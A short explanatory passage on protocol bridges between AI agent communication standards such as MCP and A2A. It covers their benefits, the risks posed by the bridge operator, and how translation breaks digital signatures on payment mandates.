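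Bridges translate between protocols without requiring everyone to agree on one. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) predicts that by 2030 MCP, A2A and Fetch.ai's Agent Chat Protocol will either have converged or be connected by a gateway such as Agentverse, the platform the paper describes. Such a bridge could give a new protocol immediate access to existing users. It would also become a bottleneck whose operator could charge fees, favour some agents or read the messages passing through it.

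A bridge that translates a signed message into another format also invalidates its digital signature. The provider would then have to rely on the bridge to report correctly that the client had authorised the $100. The agents can limit this risk by using the bridge to find each other and discuss the job, then exchanging the original signed mandate directly, provided that both can read its format.
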